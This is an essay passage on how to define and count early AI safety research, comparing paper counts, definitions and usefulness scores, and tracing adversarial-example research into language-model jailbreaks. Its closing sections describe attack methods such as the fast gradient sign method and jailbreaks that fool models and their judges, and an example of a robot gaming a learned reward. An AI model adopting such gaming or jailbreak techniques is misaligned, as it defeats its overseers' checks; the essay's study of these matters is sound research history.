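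When the team checked the model against human labels, 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety research were ones that people had also marked (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the articles that people had marked (its recall). If the check was representative, a list of 30,000 articles would contain about 22,000 correct ones and miss about 5,500 others. The true total would be around 27,500, which is close to 30,000 because the two kinds of error partly cancel, but more than a quarter of the list would be wrong. The errors may not cancel equally well for theoretical and experimental papers.

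The use of publication dates is a particular worry for anyone studying the early years. If the team treated older papers as less likely to be about safety, which is an obvious way to use a date, the model would tend to miss early papers and exaggerate the field's growth.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research, with growth of 315% over the period. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, again about 2%. ETO's topic page, *AI safety*, now covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles from American organisations, a 21% share, which implies a total of around 56,000. Each update has dropped the earliest year, so the current figures overlap with the period of the neglect claim only in 2019.

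These reports give totals for six-year periods and no separate figure for 2019. DailyAI's news article *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) puts the yearly number at around 1,800 in 2017 and over 7,000 in 2022. Steady growth between those two figures would give about 3,200 articles for 2019, but only about 25,000 for all six years. That is well short of 30,000, so the real number for 2019 was probably somewhat higher.

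The clusters that ETO highlights include ones on algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and tampering with training data, and most of the papers are not by people worried about extinction. The most productive organisations are large universities such as Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua, and the car-parts maker Robert Bosch is among the top ten companies. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the team deliberately chose a definition broader than existential risk. ETO warns readers mainly interested in longer-term concerns that its figures may describe a different body of research from the one they have in mind.

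### Papers at three machine learning conferences

A third count, from 2026, covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. These are the leading general conferences on machine learning. Its makers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classify all 55,794 papers by title and abstract. The model had to put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, with the gloss "frontier & misalignment", where frontier means the most advanced AI systems
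- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Only the first class counts as safety. In 2019 it contained 9 of the 2,701 accepted papers, or 0.3%. The number rose slowly to 48 in 2022 and then much faster, reaching 999 of 11,979 papers (8.3%) in 2026, even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS. Over the whole period, the model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety research.

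The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 narrower areas. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers. Explainable AI belongs to a different class and does not count as safety. The two are hard to separate in early papers. Many people use the terms interchangeably, and Toner and Acharya searched for both under one heading. Suppose a 2019 paper shows which parts of a photograph led a program to label it a dog. The model will probably classify the paper as explainable AI if the abstract mentions giving users explanations, but might classify it as interpretability, and therefore as safety, if the abstract mentions understanding what the network has learned. The makers of the count accept that the boundary is fuzzy, and they published the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it.

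Adversarial robustness has a similar problem. It was the largest area of safety in 2020 to 2022, but the model classified only 105 papers from those years as safety research, across all areas. Toner and Acharya's main cluster on adversarial examples had already reached 4,406 papers by 2021. Most of those did not appear at the three conferences, but the topic was popular there too, so the conferences probably accepted many more papers on it than the model counted as safety. The model likely put most of them in the class that contains reliability.

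If so, this count does not apply a pure subject rule. Two papers on the same topic can be classed differently because only one mentions misalignment or frontier systems. Authors who mention these topics usually care about them, so the count probably also partly applies the motive rule. The affiliations fit this explanation, though the numbers are small. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 were connected to a safety organisation or funder that the makers tracked, compared with 150 of the 954 that they could check in 2026.

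The list of areas also dates from 2026. It includes evaluations of dangerous capabilities, scheming by AI systems, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. Hardly anyone was writing about these subjects in 2019. The list therefore fits the safety research of 2026 better than that of 2019, so the 25-fold rise in safety research's share is probably somewhat overstated, although the field has grown a great deal.

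Only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers are on agent foundations. This is weak evidence about how much of that work people did, because a lot of it appeared on forums or in technical reports rather than at these conferences. The count's makers say it measures how far safety has entered mainstream AI research and leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts. The count also has only one year in common with the neglect claim, and nine papers are too few to show what share of early safety research was experimental.

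### Why the totals differ

Most of the gap between ETO's count of about 3,200 papers for 2019 and the conference count of nine comes from the different sizes of the pools. ETO searches all the English-language AI articles in a corpus of over 280 million scholarly articles from journals, conferences and preprint servers. The conference count starts with 2,701 papers. If 2% of those had been safety papers, as in ETO's pool, there would have been about 54. The remaining sixfold difference, between 54 and nine, presumably reflects different definitions of safety work, although safety papers may also have been rarer at these conferences than elsewhere.

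The map had over 1.9 million papers in clusters made up mostly of AI research, so Toner and Acharya's pool was as large as ETO's. But they estimated that safety might be less than 1% of AI research, against ETO's 2%. They searched for only three subjects, whereas ETO also includes bias, human oversight and some work on governance. They also accepted or rejected whole clusters, so their total leaves out relevant papers in otherwise irrelevant clusters and includes irrelevant papers in relevant ones. ETO's model judged articles one at a time.

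A different list can change the result even on the same map. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a search by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco for research on "trustworthy AI", using keywords from a US government framework for managing AI risks. They found 18 clusters in which at least 25% of the articles met their criteria. These clusters contained 29,858 articles from the previous five years, nearly twice Toner and Acharya's total, which covered a longer period. Some of the increase comes from the field's growth between the two searches, but the trustworthy AI clusters also cover privacy and fairness, which Toner and Acharya did not look for.

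Citations can also define the pool. For the database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, the author began with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had a language model pick out those clearly about safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, compared with about 2,300 in the conference count for the years since 2020. Because other papers are considered only if they cite enough of the original 350, the choice of those 350 influences which subjects are covered, much as a topic list would. The author acknowledges that the database is biased towards the original papers and under-represents blog posts.

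The treatment of neighbouring topics is the easiest of these choices to overlook, because a single word can conceal it. ETO counts fairness as safety, Toner and Acharya did not include it among their subjects, and it has a separate class in the conference count. Both ETO and Toner and Acharya count explainable AI and adversarial examples as safety. Explainable AI is not safety in the conference count, and adversarial examples seem to be only occasionally. These topics are large compared with the rest of the field, so including or excluding one can matter more than any decision about the papers that everyone agrees on.

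None of the three counts separates theoretical papers from empirical ones, so none tests the neglect claim directly. A count by subject also cannot show which work the worried researchers chose to do, because most of the papers it includes may be by other people. It is better suited to the broader question of whether anyone was running the relevant experiments.

A count of papers by subject for 2014 to 2019 would best take its topics from documents of the time. A list based only on MIRI's agenda would favour logic and decision theory, and one based only on "Concrete Problems" would favour experiments on learning systems. Using both would allow the count to include subjects from each side. The search would need to cover forums and technical reports as well as conferences.

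## Counting papers by their aim or their usefulness

The aim rule counts a paper as AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the kind or size of the harm. The usefulness rule counts a paper to the degree that its results help reduce a particular risk. Neither rule requires the authors to have worried about advanced AI. For example, a 2018 paper on how to stop a hiring program from discriminating against women would count under the aim rule. Under the usefulness rule, it might count for a lot if the risk is discrimination and for almost nothing if the risk is extinction.

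### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition

Two philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), give the fullest defence of the aim rule in *What Is AI Safety?* Under their version, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would agree if asked. "Concrete Problems", for example, describes its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour, with no minimum size of harm.

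But Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that people in the field often don't apply the definition they give. Many treat safety as mainly or only about catastrophes caused by future systems, and so regard work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Even the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which defines the field in terms of accidents, misuse and other harms, adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

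Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce them. They don't mind researchers borrowing these methods, but they don't think work should have to use them to count as AI safety. This requirement would exclude Bostrom's arguments about why an advanced AI might accumulate resources, attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and proposals to license the developers of large models.

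The two restrictions bias the count used to test the neglect claim in opposite directions. Limiting the field to future catastrophes removes many experiments on existing systems, while limiting it to engineering removes much of the argument and philosophy. The aim rule keeps all of this work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the rule by asking which definition would serve us best, instead of which one people use. They want the definition to explain what the central research programmes have in common and to help reduce harm. They have a good case on the first point, because philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power has little in common with software that detects unusual inputs, except that both are meant to prevent harm from AI. They also point out that small and large harms can have the same cause. For example, a language model's training data can lead it to produce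 both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb.

Their argument that the definition would reduce harm is weaker. They imagine a research community that adopts it and chooses projects by how much harm each should prevent, then compare it with communities that choose the same way but consider only catastrophes or only engineering. The unrestricted community does best, but they assume that it chooses well, and in practice a field with a broad definition can still spend its money badly.

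Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that work on catastrophes would get less attention under their definition. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that other work would prevent more. Readers who think extinction is fairly likely will expect the opposite, and choosing a definition can't resolve that disagreement.

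Historians have another reason to be cautious, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini are proposing a definition for people to adopt and accept that it differs from the one that guides much of the field's practice. Even if the aim rule is the best definition for the future, it may, like the subject rule, include thousands of papers by people whom nobody meant to criticise.

### What counts as an aim

The aim rule excludes some work on the ethics of AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out research on whether those who use AI to govern others have legitimate power and on how AI could enable new forms of political representation. They also leave out some work on explaining automated decisions, because someone refused a loan may be owed an explanation even if it does nothing to prevent future harm. But they allow a project with several purposes to belong to more than one field.

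The rule is harder to apply to mathematics. The immediate aim of a paper on decision theory may be to show that one theory gives better advice than another. Its authors may want this result because they hope it will eventually help someone build a safe AI. If only the immediate aim counts, the paper is not safety research, and neither is most of agent foundations. If the eventual aim counts, the rater has to find out why the authors wanted the result, which is what made the motive rule so difficult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define membership for research projects, so they could reply that a paper has the same aim as the programme it belongs to. This would work well for MIRI, which published an agenda, but less well for a professor who hasn't published one.

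Stated aims also depend on the audience. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues published "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a survey of research areas. In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author presented many of the same areas as ways to reduce existential risk. They explained that much of the 2021 paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk. The aim rule still works well here, because the areas count as safety research under either description.

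### A review of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to show what a broad AI safety field looks like in practice. On 1 November 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117.

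They then read the titles and abstracts, followed by the full texts, and kept 383 papers, about one in seven. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose lessons applied only to one narrow use, and papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. This last test is close to the aim rule, but it depends on what authors chose to write.

Most of the work they found has little to do with extinction. Their largest category of risk was noise and outliers, such as training examples with the wrong label. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which included work on agents that accept correction and on what happens when an agent can modify its own code. They also mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters: the human and social concerns behind safety work, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning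 (where a program learns from labelled examples), and adversarial attacks. The number of papers per year had been growing since 2016.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They think tying AI safety to existential risk excludes researchers who approach it in other ways, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the extinction scenarios resist safety measures in general.

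Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is good evidence that a lot of practical safety research exists, but weaker evidence about where the field's boundaries should be. Searching for "robust" was bound to bring in statistical work on noisy data, and the map of terms includes "smart grid" and "robust extreme learning machine". They acknowledge that searching mainly peer-reviewed literature left out the forums. This also excluded much of the theoretical work that critics complain about.

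They did label some papers "theoretical", meaning the contribution was purely theoretical. This makes their collection more useful for the neglect claim than the large counts of papers by subject, which have no such label.

### One name or two

Yudkowsky thinks using one name for all these harms is a mistake. He told Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans with it are different projects and need different names, since it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. He also suspected that people working on AI bias, who he said were mostly scornful of extinction risk, were broadening the term to undermine efforts against extinction. That is a guess about their motives, and the argument for separate names doesn't depend on it.

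Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argued more mildly for precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Albergotti agreed that the term had become too broad, and compared this to making a workplace safety regulator also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and that the British government's institute was trying to narrow the definition. This conflicts with Albergotti's own account, in which the phrase was used mainly by a small group worried about catastrophe for most of the previous decade, while people working on bias and surveillance saw themselves as being in separate fields. If those researchers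 did see themselves that way, the aim rule gives many papers from 2014 to 2019 a label their authors would not have used.

Andrew Critch, a researcher at CHAI who had co-written mathematical papers with MIRI staff, makes a less combative case for two names in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). He defines AI safety as getting AI systems, from self-driving cars to superintelligence, to avoid risks in general, and AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. He thinks the second, a special case of the first, needs attention that doesn't get mixed up with discussions of car safety. He also wants to keep the broader term because it names a goal that many people can agree on.

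Critch separates both from alignment. A system that does what its owner wants could still contribute to a catastrophe if the owner wanted something dangerous, or if many such systems competed destructively with one another.

His definitions suggest a simple way to handle the dispute over names. A rater can apply the aim rule to every paper and separately record whether the paper aims to reduce existential risk. This would keep Yudkowsky's two projects separate in the data, and readers who prefer the broad field could add the counts together. The rater would still have to decide how to classify papers that don't specify how large a harm they address.

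### Critch's scores

The usefulness rule classifies a paper by what its results are good for, regardless of what its authors intended. The sceptic in the thread under Cotra's post used it informally when dismissing Irving's and Leike's experiments. Critch applied something like it to whole areas of research, giving each a score out of ten.

His helpfulness scores measure how much he expects contributions to an area to reduce existential risk, given that other people may use them for other purposes. Educational value measures how much someone worried about existential risk would learn from working in the area. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed, so a fashionable area can still be neglected.

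| Area | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with conditions unlike those in training | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
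| Preference learning | Learning what people want | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended damage during a task | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
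| Accountability | Holding people responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 |

Critch calls these numbers "entirely subjective" and says he hardly deferred to other researchers. They came out of two years' work on a longer report with David Krueger. The report covers 29 research directions, and CHAI announced it in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020).

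Critch expects most of the risk to come from interactions among many people and many AI systems, so his scores favour research that could help societies govern AI. Companies will find it harder to dismiss a demand such as "AI should be fair" as impossible if computer scientists have already shown that it is technically feasible. He gives preference learning 1 out of 10 because he thinks companies will mostly use it to model customers and sell them things. He also thinks progress on alignment brings powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to agree on treaties.

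Some of these results conflict with the other rules. Christiano, Leike and Amodei's 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences easily pass the motive rule, but they belong to an area with one of the two lowest scores. Research on fairness scores six times as high, although Critch says that most of it was done without existential safety in mind. Accountability gets 8, yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini would leave much of it out of AI safety because its main aim is justice for people AI has already harmed.

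Agent foundations gets only 3 for helpfulness but has the highest educational value. To explain its importance, Critch supposes that people hand a task over to an AI system a million times, and that any one of these handovers could cause a disaster. Being 55% sure that all of them are safe requires an average confidence of about 99.99994% in each, since 0.9999994 to the millionth power is about 0.55. He thinks such confidence requires a very good understanding of how agents make decisions. But the same understanding could help someone build a powerful system that harms people, so he doesn't rate every contribution to the area as helpful.

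A score for an area can't be used as a weight for each paper in it. Critch singles out as valuable for existential safety a 2018 paper by Thomas Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organisations, although he places it in an area that scores 1.

Other researchers disputed the scores in the comments. Critch had argued that work on robustness mostly leads companies to release their systems sooner. Christiano replied that Critch was assuming a company releases a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. If the company instead decides by the total of reliability and speed, better robustness research can make the released system safer. A company that requires a total of 10 might have released a system with 4 for reliability and 6 for speed. If researchers add 2 points of reliability, the company can release an earlier version with 6 for reliability and 4 for speed. Critch answered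 that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he treats it as roughly the only factor.

Rohin Shah accepted Critch's view of the risks for the sake of argument but still disagreed with him about preference learning. Shah thought that four of the six papers Critch listed under that heading were about a different problem, how to give a system a training signal that makes it behave as desired. Solving that problem would help companies meet the demands Critch wanted them to meet. So even people who start from the same view of the risks can disagree about a paper's usefulness because they group the research differently.

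### How much outsiders contributed

In 2020 Gavin Leech roughly estimated how much academics outside the safety community had contributed to the control of AGI. Leech began with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, between 84,000 and 103,000, and tried to work out what share of their research was relevant.

Some relevant research is near-term safety work from the start. Some is research on making AI more capable that also makes it safer in the near term, such as making a system less easily confused by noise. Only part of either will help with AGI. Leech therefore used the formula

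relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI research on capabilities, CS is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with near-term safety, S is the share of AI research directly on near-term safety, and SL is the share of near-term safety research that also helps with AGI.

In a made-up example where C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%, the relevant share is 0.65%. With 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 585 people working on relevant research. Leech then applied an 80% discount, assuming that work by people who are not trying to solve the AGI problem is only a fifth as effective. This reduces the 585 to 117. One review of safety research in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism community. On these numbers, outsiders would have done slightly more than half of the work.

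The result depends heavily on SL, which multiplies everything else. If only 1% of near-term safety research helps with AGI, the outsiders' share falls to about 10%. Leech recognised that if near-term and long-term safety are separate problems, the contribution could be close to zero. The model is otherwise conservative, since it leaves out industry and every academic field except computer science. Leech was confident that the outside contribution was notable but not in the particular figures, and later wrote that the argument was sound even though the numbers were wrong.

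Buck Shlegeris, who later led Redwood Research, thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. But he guessed that the effective altruism safety community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would suggest a discount much larger than 80%. He reasoned that alignment probably needs focused attention, so people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. He also noticed that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions over two decades, then two from the safety community in a single year that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were only examples.

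It is easy to calculate how the discount and the share are related. Let there be N relevant outsiders for every insider, and let d be the discount on their work. For each unit of work by insiders, outsiders then contribute N(1 − d) units, so their share of the total is

N(1 − d) / (1 + N(1 − d)).

If there are 10 outsiders for every insider (an invented figure), an 80% discount leaves outsiders with 2 units for every 1 from insiders, or 67% of the total. To bring their share down to Shlegeris's 30%, outsiders would have to contribute only about 0.43 units for every 1 from insiders, which requires a discount of about 96%. But if there are only about two outsiders for every insider, Leech's 80% discount already gives outsiders a share of roughly 30%. So whether Leech and Shlegeris disagree about the discount depends on the ratio of outsiders to insiders, which neither of them knew well.

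Another commenter didn't know whether working without existential risk in mind makes research 10% or 98% less useful. With N at 10, outsiders would have done 90% of the work in the first case and 17% in the second. So an honest person applying the usefulness rule could reach almost any conclusion about who did most of the early safety research.

Adding up contributions can also hide gaps. One commenter pointed out that only some lines of safety research can replace one another. If a safe system needs both alignment and robustness, a lot of work on robustness doesn't make up for having none on alignment. Outsiders might have done most of the useful work while leaving an essential problem untouched.

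### Work that made AI more capable

So far the lowest score a paper could get was zero, but some people think that important parts of safety research increased the danger. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that researchers who wanted to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful and profitable. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. After early experiments in toy environments, researchers applied RLHF to language models, and it became part of the method behind ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 drew enormous investment into AI.

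Christiano has defended his work on RLHF. According to Ngo, he argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also argues that holding back such methods would have hidden what models could do, and led to faster and more abrupt progress later. Ngo doesn't find this convincing. He points to OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained only on examples. A colleague told him that this comparison probably overstates the small model's advantage, because it was trained to please the same people who judged it.

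Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising advanced AI, replied that progress on alignment will almost inevitably make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Showing that a method helped companies therefore doesn't show that it did more harm than good. Marks thought current systems could cause far more havoc than they do, and wanted a more careful account of what safety research had achieved. He also defended testing RLHF before more ambitious methods, since researchers need a simple method to compare them with. Marks acknowledged that he has a stake in the answer, but his points are reasonable.

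Another commenter argued that companies will eventually fix commercially embarrassing faults themselves, so safety researchers gain little by fixing them early and should work on problems that companies have no reason to notice. Someone else recalled that Yudkowsky had praised a paper that used human feedback to train models to summarise text, because the researchers realised that the method would break down if they pushed it too far, and then measured how much. That measurement gives the RLHF experiments some scientific value for safety, even if they also helped companies build better products.

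Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. When Marks asked for a fuller comparison of benefits and harms, Ngo answered that it would require judging what would have happened otherwise, which he didn't think anyone could do reliably. His answer is reasonable, but it is a serious problem for the usefulness rule, which requires that judgement for every paper.

If Ngo's suspicion is right, some papers should have negative weights. Shares would then stop making sense, because a group could have a negative share of the total or more than 100% of it. The weights would also keep changing as the effects of papers became known. A rater in 2026 would have to consider that the 2017 experiments on human preferences contributed to ChatGPT, which a rater in 2018 could not have known.

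Giving harmful papers negative weights would lower the experimental total most, since methods that work on real systems are easier to sell than theorems about idealised agents. A critic could then say that the early field neglected useful experiments, while someone who accepts Ngo's history could say that it ran too many harmful ones, though the two might agree about which experiments took place. The 2017 work still counts as experimental if the question is only whether worried researchers ran experiments, whatever it later contributed to ChatGPT.

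## Disputed areas: adversarial robustness and formal verification

The four rules disagree on adversarial robustness and formal verification, which both deal with the worst a trained system might do rather than its average performance. In adversarial robustness, researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and try to build models that have fewer of them. In formal verification, they try to prove that no such input exists.

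### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took a picture x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

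Here f is the network and ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change. The smallest change that makes the network mislabel a picture is hard to compute exactly, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used an approximate search, which worked on every picture tried and every network studied. After photographs were altered in ways a person could hardly see, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich".

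Random noise did much less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 left accuracy at 51% even though the digits were hardly readable. The team also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data. Changes designed to fool one network made the other misclassify 5.9% of digits, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the team enlarged the changes to 0.1, the error rates were 43% and 2.7%.

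Szegedy and his co-authors presented this as a puzzle about how networks generalise, asking why a network that handles new pictures well can be fooled by pictures almost identical to ones it classifies correctly. They also hoped that training on adversarial examples would improve accuracy on ordinary ones. They did not give safety or security as a reason for the work.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are close enough to a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If someone shifts each of n inputs to the simple model by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 inputs, an ε of 0.01 and an m of 0.1, the total rises by 10, although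 no input has moved by more than 0.01.

If so, a single step should be enough to find a damaging change. Their fast gradient sign method computes it as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where J is the network's error on picture x with correct label y, and θ stands for the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the effect on the error of a small change in each pixel, and the method moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the error larger. With ε at 0.25, one kind of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. After adversarial training, which means training on altered pictures as well as ordinary ones, the figure was 17.9%. Error on ordinary digits fell slightly too.

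Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote about understanding and improving networks, not about danger. Their method has held up better than their explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the direction the method chooses than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the explanation.

### Who first called it safety

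People worried about advanced AI were slow to count work on adversarial examples as safety research. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; first released in 2015) discusses computer security at some length but does not mention adversarial examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) does not include them among its five problems, the closest of which is distributional shift.

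Verification researchers were among the first to use the word "safety" for work on adversarial robustness. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), by Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and two colleagues, is about proving that small changes to an input won't alter a network's answer. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues called adversarial robustness "a safety consideration". *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) covers attacks, defences and verification together. By then, people worried about advanced AI had also accepted the topic as safety work, judging by the 2018 lists from which Toner and Acharya took search terms.

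A rater who takes safety topics from documents of 2014 to 2016 would probably exclude adversarial examples, unless they argued that these are a kind of distributional shift. A rater who uses a list from 2018 would include adversarial examples, and therefore the largest cluster in Toner and Acharya's count.

### Did the attacks match any real danger?

By 2018 there were dozens of papers on defences, and many presented small changes to pictures as a security threat. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and two colleagues (2018) asked whether anyone would attack a system this way.

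"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports that well over fifty papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture, may change it only slightly, and wins if the classifier makes a mistake. The paper also reports finding no compelling example, despite looking for one, of a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable.

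The standard example of an adversarial attack was a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer et al. pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and that the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Spammers and malware writers can write whatever they like, so they don't start from a random example and change it slightly. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping.

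They also tested the best defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under the usual rules. When they changed only the background of each picture, by as much as they wanted, the defended network got every digit wrong, though a person could still read them. In another test, they drew a line at random across the digit and typically needed about six tries to fool the network. Earlier work had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors reported.

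Gilmer and colleagues noted that the research had begun with "no security motivation attached", and suggested the defence papers might do better as contributions to machine learning. Goodfellow added in a footnote that basic research on small changes could still matter for security.

This is strong criticism of the justifications given in the defence papers, but it is about human attackers and the products of 2018. It doesn't show that rare errors are harmless, and the same paper contains some of the best evidence that they aren't. In earlier work on an artificial data set, Gilmer and others had found that an adversary could reliably find errors even when a model failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary test cases. A very low average error rate therefore gives little protection against something that searches for errors.

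### The case for and against counting robustness

The best argument for counting robustness as safety research is that AI systems, and not only people, can search for a network's errors. Gilmer and his co-authors describe adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot to get high scores from a network that rates how clean a room looks. Training then rewards the robot for any behaviour that the network wrongly scores highly, such as pushing rubbish under a rug. A more capable robot is likely to find more of these errors. Safety researchers need to rule out the worst case here, and adversarial examples gave them an easy way to study worst cases in existing systems.

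The argument against counting adversarial robustness as safety work is that people already had other reasons to do it, which is the reasoning behind Riedel and Deibel's "written anyway" test. Google employed several people who wrote the founding papers. Spam filtering, an older contest between attackers and classifiers, had obvious commercial value. Academics had a problem with clear rules and a number to improve, which Gilmer and his co-authors thought helped explain why there were so many papers.

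Those incentives are a good reason for donors to spend money elsewhere, but a poor reason to exclude the work from safety research. Airlines have commercial reasons to prevent crashes, and people still call that work aviation safety.

The motive rule excludes both founding papers and most but not all of their successors. "Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples" (2018) arguably passes, since Steinhardt, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote "Concrete Problems". Gilmer and his co-authors list it among the papers that study very small changes, so the motive rule can classify two papers differently even when they set the attacker the same task.

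Under the aim rule, the two founding papers probably fail, because their aim was to understand networks and make them more accurate, but a much weaker defence paper from 2018 passes if it states the aim of protecting self-driving cars. Gilmer et al. found that security-motivated papers only occasionally mentioned real-world examples and almost never discussed them at length, so a rater could reasonably require more than an opening sentence about cars.

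Under the usefulness rule, the 18 broken defences deserve little credit for improving robustness, although breaking them taught researchers how to test later ones. Critch's low score for out-of-distribution robustness, a neighbouring area, reflects pessimism. For anyone who doesn't share it, the classification depends largely on whether the early results helped with later systems.

### What carried over to language models

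Many robustness researchers now work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests its developers trained it to refuse. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the move to language models has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They add that even the old toy problem, in which an attacker may change each pixel by a tiny fixed amount, remains largely unsolved.

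An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. For language models, nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers often use another language model to judge answers, and attackers may be able to fool that model too. Attackers can also write any text. Text is made of separate units that can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, so methods like Goodfellow's work less well. Rando and colleagues report that people writing prompts by hand still found worse failures than automated attacks did.

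*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) covers the earlier practices in more detail. The basic mathematics still applies. If δ* is the largest change in output an attacker could cause, any successful attack gives a lower bound on δ* and any proof of robustness gives an upper bound. The advice not to rely on keeping a defence secret also still applies. Some early defences for language models failed against simple modifications of known attacks, much as the image defences had.

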